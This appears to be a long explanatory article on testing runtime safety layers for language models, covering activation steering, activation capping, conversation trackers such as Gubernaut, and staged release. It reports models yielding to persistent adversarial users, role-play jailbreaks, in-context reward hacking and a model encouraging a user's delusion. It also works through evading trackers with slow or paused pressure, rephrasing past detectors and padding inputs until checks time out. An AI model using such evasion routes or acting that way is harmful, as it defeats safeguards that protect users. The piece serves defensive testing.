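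On both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also caused more side effects overall. In general, a stronger push increased both. One of the stronger methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the 9B model, while the model's other scores fell by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. That method already varies its push from token to token according to the activations, so a conditional design alone doesn't remove side effects. Activation steering lets a developer adjust the strength continuously and reach strong effects, which may be worth the side effects in some products.

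To choose a strength for each method, Yang and colleagues combined the scores for concept, relevance and fluency, each from 0 to 2, in a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

which they set to 0 if any of the three is 0. A reply that scores 2, 2 and 0 therefore gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This prevents a very strong push from winning with unreadable text. They chose the strength on the same English prompts that they used for evaluation, which they acknowledge may make the results somewhat optimistic. When they kept the strength and changed the language of the prompts, the concept often came through as clearly as before, but replies became less fluent and less relevant. A developer who checked only whether the steering still worked in Korean would have missed this.

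A small forum study also found that steering made replies less coherent, while plain prompts didn't. It tested two Llama models, with ten steering goals and 30 prompts for each. Neither study tested a large recent model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes steering the reasoning of a trillion-parameter model as it runs, but reports no measurements of side effects.

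A developer can't reliably predict side effects from how similar two steering directions are, such as those for frankness and rudeness. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found that similarity explained at most 23% of the effect. The effects were often lopsided too. Steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The paper proposes a different forecasting method that ranks the likely side effects, which could help a developer decide what to test first.

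### Replies that change course halfway

The side effects a tester sees can also depend on which part of a reply they read. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a steered model sometimes interrupts itself and starts again, even with the steering still on.

The researchers asked five models to explain 38 everyday subjects, such as how to add fractions, while steering them towards an unrelated concept. The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire also used in its personal-data filter. For each concept, the researchers set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model then split each reply into attempts, starting a new one wherever the steered model said something like "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

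Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in this way in fewer than 1% of replies. None of the models started again in 7,892 replies without steering.

In one example, the researchers steered the 70B model towards body positions and asked it how to calculate probability. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a proper explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends. Internal features associated with off-topic text stayed about twice as active after such corrections as in replies that were on topic from the start.

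A test that scored only the opening sentences would give the probability reply 0 and miss both the recovery and what remained of the steering afterwards. In the homework app, the same test could count a failure as a success, because the model might open with frank criticism, then take it back and call the essay wonderful.

At a rate of 3.8%, such recoveries would raise an average score by less than three points, even if each one added 75. But a developer who steers a model to prevent something dangerous may care a lot about one reply in 26. The real rate could also be higher, because McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, not replies in which the model returned to the subject without saying so.

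It is still unknown whether models resist useful steering in this way. The researchers steered only towards irrelevant concepts, and they left out abstract ones because models have trouble noticing that kind of steering. Frankness is fairly abstract, so a model may be less likely to resist steering towards it.

The restart rate also depended on steering strength and was highest slightly below the calibrated level. Stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. With one strength for all concepts, the restart rate never exceeded 2.7%, because the same strength produced gibberish for some concepts and had little effect for others. A developer who steers several behaviours therefore needs to calibrate the strength separately for each one.

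### Capping on the Assistant Axis

Activation capping is meant to avoid pushing on a model's activations constantly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from research programmes including Anthropic's, used it to limit a model's tendency to leave its usual helpful character. The researchers asked models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activations during role-play from the average during ordinary replies. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, with the usual assistant at one end.

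To set the floor, the researchers scored 912,000 replies along this axis, some in the usual character and some in other roles. A floor at the 25th percentile of these scores gave the best balance between safety and ability. They applied it at neighbouring layers within each model, eight of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The safety test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Without steering, such prompts had worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so at least a quarter would still work after a 60% reduction. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers compared many floors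 and positions on these measures and reported the best combination, so the result probably looks a little better than it would on new prompts.

The paper sets the floor for capping at about the average score of the model's ordinary replies. If those scores are spread evenly around their average, capping would slightly alter about half of ordinary replies, although Anthropic says that it acts only outside the normal range and can leave most behaviour untouched. The four ability tests suggest that this does little harm to performance on exams and short exercises, but they don't cover creative writing. Capping might make a novelist's bitter narrator polite, since the paper found that requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end.

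None of these results came from real users. For the longer case studies, a person or another language model played the user. In one, a simulated user became convinced that he was awakening a conscious AI, and Qwen encouraged him. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with capping, and Qwen gave more careful answers. This test was open-loop because the user's later messages were replies to the uncapped model. A user who had received the careful answers might have calmed down or argued harder.

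The floor also came from English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) found the corresponding axis in 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the average score of the model's ordinary replies was below the English floor. A layer meant to act only on unusual replies would therefore often push on ordinary ones too in those languages. The average was furthest below the floor in languages with little text online, so replies in those languages would get the strongest push.

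Yoo and colleagues didn't run the cap, so they can't say how much worse the replies would be. Their steering experiments give reason for caution about claiming a large effect. Across nine languages, a strong push towards the assistant end reduced harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9% of replies. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference, 1.8 percentage points at the only positive strength where the result was statistically significant. The English direction may therefore work fairly well in other languages even if the English floor is wrong for them. Developers can check the floor by recording how often capping acts on ordinary messages in each language and how far it moves the scores.

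### Reminders inserted into the text

A developer can also steer by inserting text, as Anthropic does when it adds a reminder to the user's message in long chats with Claude. This requires no access to activations, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a well-chosen prompt is hard to outperform. But a reminder has no α to adjust, so the developer has to change the wording to make it stronger or weaker, and a small change in wording may have a large effect or none.

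McKenzie and colleagues tested one such instruction by adding a sentence to each question that told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself wandering off. When they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an irrelevant concept, the instruction raised the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share that improved from 3.8% to 14.8%. The model tried to correct itself more often but no more successfully, since about half of the restarts helped with or without the instruction. First attempts also scored about the same.

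A developer who counted only phrases such as "let me try again" would see a fourfold increase and might overlook that about 68% of replies still contained no restart. The quality of the finished reply is the better measure. The experiment also tested the sentence within a single question, so it doesn't show whether a reminder keeps working when the app repeats it over 50 messages.

Reminders and activation steering can also interfere with each other. If the homework app steers the model towards frankness and also reminds it to stay on track, the model might treat the frankness as a distraction and correct it. Nobody has measured this for a useful correction, but the developer can easily test it by running each method alone and then both together.

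### A test for the homework app

The developer can put these findings together in one test before any pupil uses the steered model.

1. Collect a range of inputs. They should include pupils who beg for praise and pupils who ask for harsh criticism, with both good and bad essays, in every subject and language the app supports. For each kind, count how many replies became franker, how many became less frank and how many now criticise correct work.

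2. Choose the strength on one set of inputs and report results on another. On the second set, also try no steering and a few strengths on either side of the chosen one. If a slightly stronger push ruins the text, the chosen strength leaves little room for unusual messages. A random direction of the same size is a useful control, because any strong disturbance may make replies less flattering.

3. Let the model finish each reply, at the length pupils would see. Score the beginning and the end separately, and have people read the replies that change course. A reply that recovers may still contain odd remarks left over from the steering.

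4. Test unrelated abilities on the same questions with and without steering, and count changes in both directions. If steering spoils 40 correct answers out of 1,000 and repairs 20 wrong ones, accuracy falls by only two points although 60 answers changed. Include tasks close to the target, such as comforting a pupil who has failed an exam, where extra frankness could do harm.

5. Compare the result with a plain instruction to be frank about mistakes. The developer should spend as much effort on its wording as on choosing α, and score it on the same inputs for both frankness and side effects. If the instruction does as well, the app doesn't need activation steering.

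## Testing layers that follow a whole conversation

A tracker's decision depends on the whole conversation so far, so a tester can't judge it from single messages. The same complaint may call for an intervention after nine hostile turns but not after nine friendly ones. Developers build trackers because language models often behave differently late in a long conversation than at the start.

### How behaviour drifts

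In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows, but gave no figures.

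Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured a decline of this kind under constant pressure. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. In the short version of the experiment, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every step, up to the sixth reply. In the long version, they ran 2,500 conversations for each model and request, up to the 51st reply. The table gives the share of replies labelled safe.

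| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Two requests are too few to show how quickly models in general give in, and nobody checked the classifier's labels. Still, all six combinations declined a lot, and a test that stopped at the first reply would have rated the models as nearly safe.

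The simulated user's messages tended to become milder as the conversation went on, while the model's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They also warn that a message can look mild and still pursue the harmful goal. A tracker that scores only the user's messages could therefore become less strict as the replies get worse, so it should probably score the replies too.

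Models also drift when nobody is attacking them. In *The Assistant Axis*, GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations with Qwen 3 32B on each of several subjects. Qwen's activations moved well away from its usual assistant character in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, but stayed in the usual range for coding and writing. A developer who tested a tracker only on long coding sessions would see very little of the drift the tracker is meant to catch. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which an older model, talking to itself, drifted noticeably within eight rounds.

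Drift can eventually stop growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats it as a random process that stays within bounds rather than an inevitable decline. Suppose each turn removes 20% of the accumulated drift and adds one new unit. The drift then levels off at five units, and a 15-turn test gets within 4% of that level. If drift kept growing, no fixed test length would be enough. Salmani and Lewis's results fall between these two cases. On average, the safe share fell by 47 percentage points between the first and sixth replies and by 19 over the next 45 replies, but it was still falling near the end.

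A steering correction can also fade. *Model vs. User* (2026) tested four steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, in conversations where both the steering and the user pushed the model to value power over universalism. With all four methods, the replies moved towards power for the first three or four turns. With one method, the replies favoured universalism again by the seventh turn, as the unsteered model tends to do. Another method kept its effect, and the other two lost part of theirs. A four-turn test would have missed these differences. Unsteered conversations also changed over time, so the tester needs unsteered conversations of the same length for comparison.

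### What OpenAI measured later

OpenAI built a test from long conversations that were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

The same announcement gives both test results and estimates from live traffic, which is rare, although they are for a retrained model rather than a tracker. On a test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated a drop of 65%. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the drops were 94% in the test and about 80% live. For self-harm and suicide, they were close, at 61% in the test and 65% live, though the live figure also reflects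 other safeguards that OpenAI had added. OpenAI warns that its live estimates may change substantially because such conversations are rare. If the estimates are roughly right, the tests overstated the improvement in two of the three areas.

In 2026, OpenAI described a layer that follows a user across separate conversations. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model writes short factual notes called safety summaries, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. For example, a question about medication might look ordinary without a note that the same person talked about suicide the day before.

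According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the summaries and related training improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

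The tests used conversations that imitated high-risk situations. Graders gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because an inaccurate summary can affect every conversation in which ChatGPT uses it. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

### How Gubernaut keeps its score

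Sharma's Gubernaut is a much smaller tracker, meant to keep a model from becoming heated or defensive when a user attacks it. His paper describes how the system works and how it went wrong. The paper is unreviewed, and Sharma founded the organisation behind the system. He published the models' replies and the judges' scores, but withheld the controller's constants, the prompts, the judges' scoring instructions and the test messages.

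A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each message from the user and gives it two numbers. Intensity, *I*, runs from 0 to 1. Valence, *v*, runs from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly. Ordinary code then computes the provocation:

P = I · max(0, −v)

An angry message with an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of −0.5 has a provocation of 0.4. An equally intense but friendly message has a provocation of zero. The controller adds the provocation to a running score, which Sharma calls arousal:

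new score = clip(old score + gP − d)

The constant *g* sets how strongly provocation raises the score, *d* is how much the score falls each turn, and "clip" keeps the result within fixed limits. A separate statistic measures how repetitive the user's recent messages are.

The controller then chooses one of four "postures". Each adds an instruction to the model that writes the reply and limits how random its choice of words can be:

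- The default posture asks for calm replies based on evidence.
- When the score is high, or a single message is hostile enough, the controller tells the model to respond to the evidence and not to mirror the hostility.
- When the conversation is going in circles, it tells the model to look for a new angle.
- For a few turns after an attack, if the latest message isn't hostile, it tells the model that the tension is over.

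As Sharma argues, an attacker can't take over the controller with hidden instructions, because it receives only numbers. But the small model that produces those numbers and the model that writes the reply both read the user's text, so an attacker could try to fool either one. Sharma accepts that the reply model is exposed and that a hostile request in a warm tone can pass as friendly. He hadn't yet tested the system against deliberate attacks of this kind.

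### What the Gubernaut test measured

Sharma tested the Gubernaut controller with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model answered the same messages with and without the controller, and all four models then rated every reply from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive), giving 16 combinations of writer and judge. One set of tests used 17 single messages, three of them neutral, and each model answered every message three times. The other set used five scripted conversations of ten turns each.

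The replies with Gubernaut were calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Sharma had decided in advance that the goal was to win all 16, and he reports that he missed it. The table shows the average reduction in the four judges' ratings. The figures for the scripts are averages of the per-judge figures he publishes.

| Model writing the replies | Reduction on single messages | Reduction over ten-turn scripts |
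|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The gain was largest for the models that were most reactive without the controller. GPT-5.5 averaged only 1.26 on the scripts without it, close to the minimum of 1, so there was little left to improve. Its developer interface also didn't let Sharma control the randomness, which left only the instructions. (Elsewhere he gives GPT-5.5's gain on the scripts as 0.22, which is higher than any of the four judges' figures in his own table.)

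The main results, including the 13 significant ones, come from single messages, where a running score has no earlier turns to add up. They therefore provide almost no evidence about whether following the conversation helps. The scripts test a tracker better, and the gains there were smaller for three of the four models, perhaps partly because the scripts include friendly turns, which any model can answer calmly.

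Gubernaut didn't help in every kind of conversation. In one script, the user flatters the model and then turns contemptuous, and the judges rated how much the model began to talk about itself. This tendency increased less with Gubernaut than without it in three of the models, but in Claude Opus 4.8 it increased more, by 1.17 points instead of 0.75. No people rated the replies, so it is unclear whether users would notice a difference of half a point.

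### Four failures and a missing comparison

Sharma also reports a flaw in the first version of the score, which used intensity alone. A heartfelt apology is intense, so the controller treated it as more pressure and the score rose. He added valence to the formula and tested it on apologies with new wording, and the score fell.

That exposed another problem. The replies were still defensive after the score had recovered. Sharma attributes this to the model not having been told that the episode was over. He therefore added the instruction for the turns after an attack, but it then appeared while attacks were still going on, so he had to restrict it to turns on which the user's message wasn't hostile.

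The fourth failure was in the test software. It didn't pass valence to the controller, so provocation was always zero and the posture for hostile messages never came on. The results still met the success criteria. Sharma fixed the software and reran the test, and the posture came on in all 42 hostile trials and none of the nine neutral ones.

The broken test passed even though the score was disconnected, apparently because Gubernaut also gives the model a calm default instruction, a document about its identity and a lower limit on randomness. A tester can catch such an error by recording how often each posture comes on. They can also disconnect the score on purpose and run the test again. If the results hardly change, the tracker isn't responsible for them.

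Sharma's main experiment compares all of Gubernaut with a model that has a plain assistant prompt, so it can't separate the effect of the running score from the effect of the calmer instructions. The obvious next step is to compare Gubernaut with a model that is always instructed to stay calm. Sharma calls this his most important next experiment, but he hadn't run it when he published the paper. He predicts that a constant instruction would either lose its effect during a long attack or leave the model stiff after an apology.

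Until then, Sharma's main argument that the score matters is that it rose during the attacks and fell after the apologies. But the formula makes the score fall once the hostility stops, whatever the replies are like. The judges did rate the replies to the apologies as calm, but Sharma's criterion for recovery applies only to the model with the controller. A model without the controller might also have met it.

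### Pressure that is too slow to register

The score rises only if gP is greater than d, so hostility that keeps P at or below d/g will never raise it. A tester can work this out from the formula without knowing the constants.

Suppose that g = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that the score starts at zero and can't fall below it, and that the controller acts at 0.7. A user who applies steady pressure of 0.6 adds 0.3 to the score each turn, and the score loses 0.1. It rises to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and then 0.8, so the controller acts on the fourth message. A second user applies steady pressure of 0.15, which adds 0.075 each turn. The score loses more than that, so it stays at zero however long the conversation runs. After 40 messages, the second user has applied a total pressure of 6, compared with 2.4 from the first user, without raising the score.

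Pauses have a similar effect. If a user follows each message scored 0.6 with two neutral ones, the score rises to 0.2 and then falls back to zero. The separate trigger for single hostile messages doesn't catch this user either if no message is hostile enough to set it off.

If the developer reduced d to 0.05, the score would reach 0.7 after 28 messages from the slow user. But it would also take 16 calm turns instead of eight to fall from 0.8 to zero, and ordinary irritation could add up over a long afternoon. Adding a second score that falls more slowly and triggers a milder response might work better, since the first could still fall quickly.

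Because the controller is ordinary code, the tester can look for such blind spots without a language model. They can feed the controller thousands of invented number sequences that represent patterns such as constant pressure, short bursts and slow increases, and list the ones that never trigger a response. Sharma's scripts weren't designed for this, since the attacks in his main recovery scripts last only four turns.

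Some harmful conversations contain no hostile messages, so adjusting a tracker's constants would not help it catch them. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of an AI agent that makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each transfer looks normal, but together they may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. A tracker can catch this only if it records what happened, not just how suspicious each step looked. Marín and Chaudhary propose matching the sequence of actions against known patterns, but they don't measure how well their system works. OpenAI's safety summaries also record facts rather than a score.

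### When the user can react

Sharma tested Gubernaut with fixed scripts, which made the test open-loop, although he calls the system a closed loop. A very calm reply might have ended the quarrel on the fifth turn, or sounded cold and made the user angrier, but the script continues with the same next insult either way.

Fixed scripts have the advantage that the model gets the same messages with and without the controller, so differences between the conversations can't come from the user. But *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a saved answer such as "yes" or "that one" stops making sense if the new version of an agent asks a different question. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also criticises tests with prewritten messages for producing shallow and unnatural conversations.

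*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model's outputs can feed back into its later inputs. In one example, an agent writes social media posts to attract attention. It reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more engaging, but they also become more toxic. Pan and colleagues concluded that tests on fixed datasets miss such effects. That example had no runtime layer, but a tracker can create similar loops.

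One feedback loop runs through the text of the conversation, because a refusal, warning or defensive reply stays in the context and becomes part of the input for every later reply. This is probably why Sharma's model stayed defensive after the score had recovered. Some systems create this kind of loop on purpose. The agent in *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) receives a report on its own state before every step, including its recent failures and success rate. During a 23-day run with a single operator, it diagnosed some of its own bugs, but there was no comparison run to show whether the reports helped. Repeated reports of failure might also make an agent too cautious.

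A layer's decisions also affect what the user writes next. People often rephrase a blocked question, and this can defeat a detector that performs well on single messages. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the possible wordings of a harmful question. If a user tries five of them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A tracker could raise its score after every block, but honest users rephrase too, and one false alarm would then make the next more likely for them.

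Marín and Chaudhary describe a version of this loop that affects whole groups of users. A system has little data about a group, so it applies stricter thresholds to its members. It then blocks them more often, counts the blocks as further unusual behaviour, and keeps the thresholds strict. In their own design, the automatic controller can only tighten the limits or stop the agent, so an attacker can't talk the system into relaxing them. But the controller also can't undo a mistake by itself, while Gubernaut can. That may be the right choice for a bank's payment agent, but in a support chat, a customer who swore once could get stiff answers for the rest of the conversation.

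### Corrections that overshoot

A correction can also be too strong or come too late. Suppose a tutoring bot's tone scores 4 on a scale where zero is right, positive numbers are too harsh and negative numbers are too soft. The bot tends to keep the tone of its last reply, so corrections accumulate. A tracker subtracts either half or all of the measured error. It may measure the error on the current turn, or it may get the result one turn late because another model has to score the finished reply first.

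| Turn | Half the error, on time | All of the error, on time | Half the error, one turn late | All of the error, one turn late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Applying the full correction is ideal when it arrives on time. If it arrives one turn late, the bot swings between too harsh and too soft indefinitely. On the third turn, for example, the tone is already right, but the tracker is still correcting the harsh reply from the turn before. With the same delay, applying half the correction makes the tone overshoot a little and then settle. If a developer replayed a saved conversation through this tracker, every correction would look reasonable, because it would match the error the tracker measured. The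 swings appear only when the corrections affect later replies.

A weak correction leaves some of the error in place if something keeps pushing the other way. Suppose the pupil's rudeness makes the bot harsher by one point each turn, and the tracker removes half of the error each turn. The tone settles at two points too harsh, where the correction equals the push.

Control engineers deal with these problems by combining a term proportional to the current error, a second that adds up past errors, and a third that responds to how fast the error is changing. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to steering. It shows that common methods use only the first term, which leaves an error that never goes away. A stronger push reduces the error but makes oscillation more likely. In the paper's experiments, adding the second term removed the remaining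 error but caused overshoot, which the third term reduced. The corrections went from layer to layer inside the model, though, so the study doesn't show that the method would steady a conversation from turn to turn.

Robots are closer to that situation, because each action changes what the robot observes next. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a constant push on a robot model's activations often makes the robot worse at its task, because the push doesn't adapt as the situation changes. The paper's method instead adjusts the strength of the push at each step according to the difference between a target, such as a height, and the current value. A chatbot's harshness is harder to measure than a robot's height, and a tracker that measures it badly will correct errors that aren't there.

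Feedback can also limit a correction without aiming at a target. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes a method that compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, then uses the greatest steering strength that keeps them sufficiently similar. This should prevent extreme overcorrection, but it doesn't check whether the reply has the intended quality.

Feedback within a single reply works best when software can check the result exactly. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) describes a controller for replies in JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data. The controller checks the reply at every token, makes invalid tokens less likely or impossible, and can go back a few tokens to fix an error. In 120 trials on one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 56.7% to 76.7%. The share of successful calls to other software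 rose from 28.3% to 58.3%.

In the second test, success with one of the three tools, a search tool, rose from 0% to 90%. If each tool had the same number of trials, this accounts for the whole average gain, and the other two tools together didn't improve. Cruz also found that the controller corrupts the output if it intervenes while the model is writing free text inside the JSON. It therefore has to leave that text alone, but a conversation tracker works almost entirely on free text.

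### Users played by a language model

In a closed-loop test, another language model usually plays the user. Two studies compared such simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for AI agents.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed too little frustration or ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

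Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the benchmark's shopping tasks. They found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Agents also failed in different ways with simulated users than with people.

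Neither study tested a tracker, but both give reasons to doubt closed-loop tests that rely on simulated users. A tracker like Gubernaut reacts to frustration, which the simulated users in the larger study didn't show. In a test with such users, the tracker would rarely act, and when it did, the users would probably accept the correction politely. The test would therefore provide little evidence about false alarms, rephrased questions or anger at a refusal.

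Telling the simulator to be difficult helps only somewhat. Salmani and Lewis instructed theirs to be persistently adversarial, yet its messages became milder in long conversations. The messages may have become more indirect, but the simulator may also have drifted from its role, as the model it was testing had. A tester should therefore check late in the conversation whether the simulated user is still following its instructions.

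It is better to measure what real people do first. The developer of the tutoring bot could ask a few dozen volunteers to use it with the tracker on, and count how often they rephrase, object, change the subject or leave after an intervention. If a third of the volunteers leave and the simulated users never do, the developer needs to change the simulator before relying on its results. The comparison should be made separately for different groups of users, given what Seshadri and colleagues found about dialects.

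Once the simulator is good enough, the developer can measure the effect of an intervention by running a conversation until the tracker is about to act, then making two copies. The tracker acts in one copy and does nothing in the other. The simulated user continues each copy several times, because a single continuation could go well or badly by chance. The developer compares the replies after one, five and 20 turns, and records how long the tracker takes to stop intervening. A third copy, with a constant instruction in place of the tracker, would provide the comparison that is missing for Gubernaut.

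The developer can use the same method to measure the harm from false alarms. They pick random points in harmless conversations, force the tracker to act there, and see whether the conversation recovers. If most users get their answer within two turns, the developer can use a lower threshold. If many conversations end with a second false alarm or the user leaving angry, the false alarm rate from single messages understates the harm, and the threshold should be higher.

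## Releasing in stages and watching for change

A layer may seem to work in tests with volunteers and simulated users, but the product's own users may still surprise the developer. Releasing the layer in stages limits the damage, because each stage adds one more real condition.

| Stage | Users' messages | Replies | Can users react to the layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Real, from past weeks | Newly written by the version about to be released | No |
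| Shadow deployment | Real and current | The ones users receive | No |
| Limited release | Real and current | The ones users receive | Yes, for a share of users |

The developer should first check that the live software is the same as the software used in the earlier tests, because a difference can make the results of every stage misleading.

### Checking that the live system is the tested one

A product may run a newer version of the model than the one tested, add different instructions, split long inputs at different points or combine token scores differently. Any of these can shift a detector's scores without causing an error, much as Gubernaut's test software ran normally while its provocation score was stuck at zero. The simplest check is to send a few hundred stored messages through the live system and compare each message's score with its score in the test. Comparing only the averages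 could hide errors that cancel out.

The scores don't have to match exactly. Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of graphics processor. Of the 17 points they examined in the computation, only one had identical activations, but the probe's false alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every point. The developer should therefore look for messages on which the layer's decision changes, or scores that differ by much more than rounding would explain.

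How the software formats a conversation can matter more than the hardware. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to judge from a model's internal state whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer. In a check on one model, monitors trained on replayed conversations did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live ones, as long as the tokens were the same, which helps developers who need to recompute activations from stored text. Packing the same words into a single message lowered AUROC by 0.004 to 0.014 across four models, while rewording the user's message lowered it by 0.07 to 0.10.

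Oldfield and colleagues trained a new monitor for each version of the text, so those losses are probably smaller than they would be in a product whose developer trains a probe on one format and accidentally runs it on another.

The developer also has to decide what happens when the layer doesn't return a result in time. If one check in 1,000 exceeds its time limit, 1,000 of every million exchanges will have no result. If the app blocks them, it wrongly interrupts about twice as many people as a detector with a 0.05% false alarm rate does. If the app lets them through, the average miss rate barely changes, but long inputs are the most likely to time out, so an attacker could pad a request until the check fails. Sending timed-out exchanges to a slower check and holding the reply until it finishes avoids both problems but delays the reply.

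Steering and trackers can fail less visibly. If the software that inserts a reminder crashes, the model writes an ordinary reply and nobody gets an error message. If a server restarts during a conversation, a tracker may start again from zero. The developer can check for these failures by switching the layer off, slowing it down and restarting it during a test conversation.

One successful check isn't enough, because the live system can change later without an announcement. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 while the developer interface stayed the same. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests. Running the stored messages every day would give a developer a chance to notice such a fault.

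### Replaying past conversations

In a replay, the developer takes real conversations from recent weeks, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the version about to be released write the next reply. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation, and can repeat the measurements after release to check the forecast's accuracy. A developer can test a new layer by running the replay with the layer switched on. A detector that reads only users' messages doesn't need new replies.

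*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's replays of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for its GPT-5 series. Automatic graders checked for 20 kinds of bad reply, from hateful content to deceiving the user about a tool. OpenAI finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team looked at the production results, although it had improved the replay software after the model's release. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

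| Kind of reply | GPT-5.2, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 14.3 | 25.1 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 26.2 | 15.9 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 37.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 100.3 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in the first four rows and wrongly in the last two, where the real changes were small. The self-harm row shows why a developer should replay both the old and new versions, since comparing GPT-5.4's replayed rate of 5.5 with GPT-5.2's live rate of 5.0 would have suggested an increase. Two replays share many distortions, so the difference between them is more reliable than either figure alone.

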